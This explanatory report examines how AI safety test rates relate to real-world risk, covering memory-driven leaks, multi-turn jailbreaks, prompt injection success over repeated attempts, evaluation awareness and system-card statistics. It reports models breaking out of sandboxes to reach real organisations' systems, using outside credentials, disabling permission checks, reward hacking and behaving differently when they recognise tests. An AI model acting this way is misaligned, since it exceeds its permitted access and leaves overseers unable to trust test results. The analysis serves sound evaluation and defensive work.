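Feedback can also make an agent safer. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, placed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in five small grid worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. After each step, the agent received one bit indicating whether the step had been dangerous, but not why. After every three episodes, the model wrote a new set of rules for itself. Only these rules carried over between calls to the model.

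The agents found safe behaviour within one or two rounds of rule-writing. Gallego gives this as 5 to 15 episodes, although one or two rounds would be only three to six episodes in the grid worlds, and five to ten in a set of text scenarios with five episodes per round. In the final round, the median number of warnings was zero in all five worlds for Claude and in four of the five for Gemini, according to the paper's text. (Its table gives zero for Gemini in all five.)

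Gallego ran the same loop without the warnings, so Claude saw only the visible reward. In a world where pushing a box into a corner does irreversible harm, Claude took the harmful route, which earned 45 points, compared with 43 for the safe route. With warnings, it learned to take the safe route. But in a world where a tempting item made the agent lose control of its movements, Claude learned to avoid the item from the visible reward alone, because taking it also ruined the score.

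In a third environment, a boat race, Claude could go in a safe direction or an unsafe one. It chose the safe direction when it had a fixed instruction and no feedback. After it reflected on reward alone, its median safety score fell from 20 to −10. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the result does not fit Wan and colleagues' definition. The model may have drawn the wrong lesson from its results.

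These experiments used only three random seeds, and the danger signal was unusually good because it came immediately and directly from the hidden score. When Gallego added false warnings to half of the safe steps, the safety score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the most sensitive world. The experiment did not test missed dangers, which are probably more common than false warnings in some real monitoring systems.

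### Failures that grow with memory

An agent's memory can cause failures even when every earlier task was harmless. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical office assistant that stores notes about one diabetic patient. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves the notes about the first patient and copies private details from them into its reply.

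Counting failures over time would not show whether memory caused them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, sent between January 2000 and August 2001. Total failures rose as the agent worked through the messages, whether or not it had memory. Enron was approaching collapse, and its emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

To separate the two causes, the researchers held the test requests fixed:

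1. Build the agent's memory from the first 200 tasks, then the first 400, and so on.
2. At each stage, give the agent the same 40 test requests without saving them to memory.
3. Answer each request again without any memory.
4. Count a memory failure if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without it is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to the memory.

The rate of memory failures generally rose as the memory grew. In two artificial office settings, it reached roughly 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old material, but stayed at about 10% to 20% for a system that used mainly recent material. The upward trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the earlier tasks, so the content of the memory seems to have mattered more than the order in which it arrived.

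These percentages do not estimate failures in ordinary use, because the 40 requests came from a set that had caused trouble in a pilot test. A random set of harmless requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The counting rule also ignores requests that the agent handled safely with memory but unsafely without it, so it does not measure the net effect of memory. Subtracting the failure rate without memory from the rate with memory would measure it.

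The researchers tested a second kind of agent, which works directly on a user's computer and keeps its notes in plain files. They filled its memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine software work and gave it 20 tasks in which it might expose a password or similar secret. Failure rates rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. For GPT-5.4, they reached 10% (two of 20 tasks) on one platform and 30% (six of 20) on the other.

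Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a long memory draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine notes about passwords and settings make them seem normal to share. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. Filling the memory with the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help separate them, because it would add length without making secrets seem routine.

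Other experiments compare an agent before and after it has gathered experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested how a programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B responded to harmful requests. After the agent received strategies distilled from its earlier work, the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) made a similar comparison for agents that browse the web or do household tasks, again without changing the underlying model.

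Read-only tests leave out the risk that a bad answer enters the agent's memory and influences the next one. *MemEvoBench* (2026) includes this risk by running three rounds, storing the agent's answer after each, and adding feedback from a simulated user biased towards unsafe behaviour. This is closer to real use, but a rise in failures could come from the stored answers, the feedback or both. Running the three rounds with and without the simulated user would separate the two effects.

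### Language models in repeated games

Language models in repeated games usually receive a record of earlier rounds, so their behaviour can change with experience. Whether behaviour in the first round predicts behaviour in later rounds depends on the game and the model.

In repeated auctions, a model's early bids can be a good guide to its later ones. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) had GPT-4o bid over 15 rounds. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid, a measure of how far bids differed from the theoretical prediction averaged 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. In second-price auctions, it rose from 0.128 to 0.145. This increase was not statistically significant, but with so few rounds the test could easily have missed a modest change.

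*When Agents Lie* (2026) gives average payoffs for groups of identical models over ten rounds of several games. Payoffs in the Diners game barely changed between rounds, and GPT earned 2.00 in every round. But in the Volunteer game, the first round was misleading. In the usual version of this game, everyone loses if nobody volunteers, but volunteering lowers the volunteer's own payoff.

| Model in the Volunteer game | First round | Second round | Tenth round |
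|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.12 | −0.99 | −1.53 |
| Claude | −5.00 | −0.52 | −1.45 |
| Llama | −5.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

GPT did far better than Claude and Llama in the first round, but Llama did best in eight of the nine later rounds. Claude and Llama both averaged exactly −5.00 in the first round, which suggests that none of their players volunteered, perhaps because identical models with identical information made the same choice. The players then had a record of that round, which gave them a reason to choose differently.

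First-round differences can also fade in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), the models' behavior differed widely at first, with Llama 3 and GPT-4o at the extremes, and later converged. A one-round test would have overstated the lasting difference between the models.

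In another version of the game, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through all 15 rounds. However, the models did not know when the game would end. People who know which round is last often stop cooperating near the end, so this result does not show how the models would behave if they knew.

Repeating a game can reveal effects that a single round does not. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), the form of the messages between players affected some models more when games were repeated. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that models' wins and score differences increased with the number of rounds. The same small advantage in every round would also produce this increase, so a growing gap in total scores is not evidence of learning.

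### Requests that continue over several turns

Safety testers often compare a harmful request made in one message with one that continues over several messages, or turns. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, made this comparison for agents with tools such as a web browser or a database. They used 365 harmful tasks, each with a single-message and a multi-message version. The multi-message versions averaged 3.19 messages.

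The longer versions raised the share of harmful tasks completed by an average of 16.1 percentage points across six models, with increases ranging from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two versions are fairly comparable because they have the same harmful aim. But another model wrote the sequences of messages in advance, so the increase does not measure what a person could achieve by learning from refusals.

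Li and colleagues also let agents practise with each tool in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and save lessons about what could go wrong. These lessons reduced harmful completions in the longer versions by an average of 30% (probably also percentage points). As in Gallego's grid worlds, experience clearly focused on danger made the agents safer.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells security products for AI systems. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against five of the models.

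| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok had almost the same single-turn rate, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models and Grok the highest. Two other Amazon models also had much lower multi-turn rates. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn rate from 88% to 43%.

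An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that success rates for multi-turn attacks were two to ten times as high as for single-turn ones, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. This ratio does not apply to every model, since Amazon's models had lower rates for multi-turn attacks than for single-turn ones.

Conley and Chang's results are good evidence that the two kinds of test can rank models differently, but they do not isolate the effect of adapting. The single-turn test used a separate bank of 2,006 prompts, many chosen because they often succeed, so the tests may differ in difficulty as well as in the number of turns. Conley and Chang also calculated the multi-turn rate per attack, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation, so it is not the share of conversations in which an attacker succeeded at least once.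 Its confidence interval is probably too narrow because attacks in the same conversation are related.

Extra attempts can raise a success rate even if the attacker doesn't adapt, so a fair comparison would give two attackers the same number of attempts and let only one see the model's answers before choosing its next message. *MT-JailBench* (2026) is a step toward this comparison. It tests multi-turn attacks under fixed conditions and compares planned changes of strategy with repeated sampling from one strategy.

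### Designs that isolate learning

To find out whether experience changes a model's behaviour, testers should keep the tasks identical and change one thing at a time.

| Comparison | Effect that it isolates |
|---|---|
| A continuing run against the same number of fresh starts | Carrying anything over, as opposed to having more chances |
| Memory on against memory off, at the same stage of a run | What the agent has stored so far |
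| Results shown against results withheld, with memory on in both | Feedback, as opposed to practice |

The second comparison also solves the problem of risky prompts dropping out early. A tester can pause a run that has had no failures, copy it, remove the memory from one copy, and give both the same next task. Both copies passed the same earlier attempts, so a difference in their failure rates must come from the memory or from chance. The tester should run the task many times on each copy, since one answer from each would be little evidence about a rare failure.

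Small experiments can detect only large effects. If memory raises the failure rate from 2% to 4%, a comparison needs about 1,100 independent runs in each group for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. With 20 tasks per group, even a rise from 0% to 10% could easily be due to chance.

If an agent stores a misleading note early on, that note can affect all 40 requests that follow. Repeating those requests a thousand times would still measure the effects of one note. Testers therefore need to build the memory several times from different sets of earlier tasks, and to treat each of these histories as one unit when they calculate the uncertainty.

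## Published safety reports and failures after release

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes the model and its safety tests. Customers and regulators mostly have to rely on these cards to judge how the model will behave over millions of attempts. Anthropic's cards are detailed enough to show which repeated-attempt rates a reader can calculate, but other developers may report their tests differently.

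### How many attempts each test makes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model that Anthropic offers with two levels of safeguards. The table shows how much repetition some of its tests involve.

| Test | Repetition | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a single message | No figure for attempts per prompt | One rate with a margin of error |
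| Conversations about covert influence campaigns | 16 scenarios, 10 conversations each | Share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout |
| Turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks | 50 starting points, 5 trials each | 245 full successes in 250 trials |
| Automated attacker against the cyber safeguards | 8 runs per model, with a limit of 400 calls for the attacker | Comparison with earlier models |
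| Monitoring of use inside Anthropic | No figure for the number of completions | Certain unwanted actions in under 0.01% of completions |

The single-message test uses harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, 94.67% (±0.73 percentage points) of Fable 5.1's answers were harmless. Anthropic does not explain the margin in its account of the test and refers readers to an earlier card for most of the method.

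If the margins are ordinary 95% intervals for independent answers, Fable 5.1's margin corresponds to about 3,600 answers, and Claude Opus 5's margin of 0.16 points on the same test corresponds to about 53,000. A reader can't tell whether those answers came from many prompts or from many repeats of a few. The share of prompts on which Fable 5.1 would fail at least once in ten attempts could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 42%.

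Anthropic reports no margin of error for results of exactly 0% or 100%. On claude.ai, its consumer website, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 100% of longer conversations about child safety. Without the website's system prompt, the result was 84%, with a margin of error of 6 points, which is the margin expected from roughly 140 independent conversations. If the website test used the same number, a model with a true failure rate of about 2% could still have received a perfect score.

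The test on influence campaigns has 160 conversations, ten for each scenario, and conversations from the same scenario provide overlapping evidence. If differences between scenarios account for 30% of the variance, the 160 conversations provide about as much evidence as 43 independent ones.

Anthropic reports the Firefox test more fully. In 250 trials each, Mythos 5.1 had 245 full successes, Mythos 5 had 221 and Opus 5 had 131. These counts still don't determine the any-of-5 rate, because Opus 5's 131 successes could have come from as few as 27 of the 50 starting points or from all 50. A small table of successes for each starting point would let readers calculate the rate.

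The automated attacker sees which requests the safeguards block and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Its attempts therefore depend on one another, so the result describes a persistent, adaptive opponent better than the formula for independent attempts could. Anthropic standardised on eight runs per model to narrow the error bars and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

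Reports on newer models also give counts for some results and only rates for others. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 gained control of a browser component in four of 410 runs with its cyber safeguards off. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that rate is about 0.3% to 2.5%. The model's harmless response rate on harmful requests was 99.71%, but calculating an interval for it would require the number of answers.

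Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1.

The test shows a clear difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1. It does not show one between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, because their rates differ by only about four failures in 1,800 scenarios. If a model's single-attempt failure rate is 3.1%, its rate of failing at least once in 10 attempts could be anywhere from 3.1% to 27%.

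### Prompt injection at several numbers of attempts

Anthropic has published success rates for prompt injection at several values of k, the number of attempts. Prompt injection hides instructions in material such as an email or a webpage, so that an agent follows them instead of the user's. The attacker can often try again easily, so a single-attempt rate would be a poor guide to the risk.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes two rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table's last column shows what the any-of-k rate would be if every test case had the same p.

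| Model | Success in one attempt | Attempts (k) | Success within k attempts | If p were the same everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | About 100% |

Every measured rate is below the figure in the last column, as expected if some cases are much harder to attack than others. Still, anyone who took the single-attempt rates for the risk from a persistent attacker would have badly underestimated that risk. Opus 4.5 resisted more than 95% of single attempts, but it withstood 100 attempts in fewer than 40% of cases.

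A Beta distribution that matches Opus 4.5's attack success rates at one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. The prediction may be too high because the benchmark includes a group of cases where attacks almost never succeed, which a single Beta distribution cannot represent. Successive attempts may also be different attacks instead of repeats of the same one, in which case the assumption of a fixed success probability p does not strictly hold.

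Opus 4.6 did much better in a restricted coding environment, where none of 200 attempts succeeded. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt success rate in the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. An average over both environments would be inaccurate for each, and a company that uses the model only for coding needs a different figure from one that lets it operate a desktop.

Progress is harder to follow when the number of attempts changes from one report to the next. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. These two figures can be compared because they cover the same number of attempts. Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% covers only one attempt, so it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was slightly worse.

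At 15 attempts, Opus 5's 2.0% was a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% and lower than Sol's 3.1% for a single attempt. These comparisons come from Anthropic's own card for Opus 5, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, so independent replication would be valuable.

Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of the scenarios the agent will meet, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 2.3% on the share that are vulnerable. Repeating the same 129 scenarios would not lower that limit.

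### What a small number of runs can miss

Government institutes also test models, but long agent runs are expensive, so the institutes may manage only tens or hundreds of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during its cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

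Suppose an institute runs an agent 122 times and finds an unsanctioned action on the internet in ten of the runs, or about 8%. If the runs are independent and equally likely to produce such an action, the chance of not seeing one is 92% in a single run, about 43% in ten runs and about 8% in 30 runs.

The estimated 8% rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. If the true rate were 4%, a test of 30 runs would miss the behaviour about 29% of the time, compared with 8% of the time at a true rate of 8%. The rate may also differ between tasks. If all ten failures came from one task, more runs on the other tasks would not have revealed the problem, so an institute should publish failures by task as well as in total.

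Success rates estimated from a few runs are just as uncertain in capability tests. Suppose one model completes a simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten runs and another in six of ten. The 95% confidence intervals for their success rates are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so the test provides little evidence that the second model is better.

A capability test shows what a model can do when told to try, often with safeguards off, so it does not show how often the model would attack a network without instructions or refuse a request to attack one. Three completed attacks are enough to show that a model has the ability, even if the confidence interval for its success rate is wide. The rate matters more for a safety property, because nearly every model will fail sometimes.

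### From test rates to real use

A test with many attempts can measure a rate very precisely but still predict behavior in real use poorly, because users send other prompts under other conditions. The single-message results in the Fable 5.1 card show that the system prompt alone can change which of two models looks safer.

| Model | Harmful answers without a system prompt | Harmful answers on claude.ai |
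|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |

Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 without a system prompt but better with the website's instructions. The margins of error are too small for chance to explain either difference. Someone choosing between the two models would need the result for the setting they plan to use. The tests left out the monitoring and filters that Anthropic adds in its products, so the share of harmful answers that reach users may be lower still.

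Anthropic deliberately grades the test strictly, and some of the counted failures were mild. Many of the flagged answers about illegal drugs discouraged drug use but included practical detail.

Longer conversations give a model more chances to go wrong. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.30% of single messages about suicide and self-harm. In longer conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of cases (±14 percentage points). With the website's system prompt, the rate for longer conversations rose to 94%.

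The two tests use different prompts and different standards, so conversation length does not explain the whole gap. But small risks at each turn add up, and the risk per turn may change, because Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

Giving a model tools also changes its safety results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best scores to date on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent with coding tools or a computer, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. For a customer who plans to run agents, the second result is more relevant than the audit scores.

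A direct check of a forecast would compare the failure rate predicted before release with the rate in a random sample of real conversations, using the same definition of failure and the same judge. If a forecast of one failure in 100,000 conversations is correct, a sample of a million would contain about ten failures. A count of ten has a 95% interval of about 5 to 18, so the check could detect a forecast that was off by a factor of five but not one that was off by 20%. People would also have to read the flagged conversations to remove the judge's false alarms.

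Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.1 show why a comparison without this preparation is hard to interpret. The model used resources from outside the weakened sandbox in 21% of scenarios. During use inside the company, monitoring caught it working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with permission checks off, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The first figure is more than 2,000 times the second, but neither can be used to predict the other, because the sandbox scenarios put the model under pressure to break out and most work inside the company probably does not.

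The two figures also use different units. A long agent task can require hundreds of completions (separate model outputs). If a task needs 200 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of an unwanted action, about 2% of tasks will include at least one such action. The monitoring rate covers only what the monitors noticed.

Developers can narrow the gap by building tests from real traffic. To find out how often Fable 5.1's filters would block legitimate defensive work, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two earlier models and had a language model select the purely defensive sessions. For a test on finding software flaws, Anthropic used traffic that its monitoring had picked out. Such a sample omits whatever the monitoring missed, so measuring an overall failure rate also requires randomly chosen conversations.

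### Very rare failures in a very large service

The number of users determines how much a low failure rate matters. Suppose 1.2 billion people each ask a service one question a week, and one answer in 100 million is a serious failure. The service will average 12 serious failures a week, and the chance of a week without any is about six in a million.

A test of a million independent attempts drawn from the same questions would have a 1% chance of including one of these failures. Without strong evidence from other sources, the developer would probably first learn of the problem from its users.

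Converting an ordinary test score into weekly failures also requires knowing how often users make the kind of request in the test. If one question in 10,000 were harmful, the service would get 120,000 harmful questions a week. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.47% on claude.ai, about 560 would get a harmful answer. If one question in 1,000 were harmful, the same rate would produce about 5,600 harmful answers. Only a sample of real traffic can show which assumption is closer.

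### Models that recognise a test

A test can match the prompts, tools and length of real tasks and still give a misleading rate if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The model may not mention its suspicion in its answer or reasoning. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and notes that the model does not always verbalise it.

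Anthropic checks the model's internal signals for unspoken awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading those signals reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

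These percentages measure how often awareness seemed to affect a choice, but not whether it made the model safer or more dangerous. The LessWrong article's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic accepts that the models' suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured failure rate can be lower than its real one. Suppose a model recognises 43% of tests, never fails those, and fails 2% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 1.14%. If it would also have failed 2% of the recognised tests had it not recognised them, and it never mistakes real use for a test, its real failure rate is 2%, less than twice the measured one.

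The error is far larger if the model mainly recognises the tests it would otherwise be most likely to fail. Suppose it would fail 20% of the recognised scenarios in real life and only 0.1% of the others. The measured rate is then 0.057%, and the real rate would be about 8.7%, or 150 times as high. This is plausible because a scenario with an unusually strong temptation may also look unusually artificial.

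More attempts would give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate, but would not correct the error in either example. A tester could instead run two versions of each scenario the same number of times, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. The difference in failure rates would estimate the effect of those signs, though the model might still recognise some of the more realistic versions as tests.

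Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured failure rate. A model that believes nothing in its environment is real may take risks that it would avoid with real systems. Testers who assume that awareness always hides failures would then overestimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. The model could still take the same risks with a real system if it mistook the system for a simulation.

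Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of its assessment: evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and some misaligned behaviour that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. A model that could deliberately misbehave at very low rates would be even harder to catch. The Fable 5.1 card has a section on whether the model can intentionally act at such low rates.

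### Incidents without a known number of runs

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

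These failures happened during testing, not in customers' use of released products, but they affected real organisations. They also show how hard it is to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access during a cyber test. If each of the three incidents counts as one transcript, the rate is about one in 47,000, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 230,000 to one in 16,000.

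That search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, a rate about 2,600 times lower than the first. The rate is lower because the larger set included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and many other records in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible, not because the models had become safer between the two searches. The incident rate for cyber tests with accidental internet access can only be calculated from the number of those tests, which may be well below 141,000.

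All four incidents occurred in tests from the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The error put a whole group of runs at risk, so the runs lacked the independence that the formula for fresh attempts requires. No number of repeats in a correctly isolated environment would have revealed the problem.

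Failures can also spread between agents. Suppose 1,000 agents work separately, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox. The chance that at least one escapes is about 9.5%, and the expected number of escapes is 0.1. If the first agent to escape tells the others how, and they all follow, the chance of any escape is still 9.5%, but the expected number rises to about 95. Testing agents one at a time, however often, would measure the one in 10,000 chance correctly but would not reveal that escapes can spread through the group.

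Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 reports that, after these incidents, the company broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Scenarios modelled on real incidents can show whether a new model repeats a known failure, but they provide less evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic acknowledges that the broader tests still have limits.
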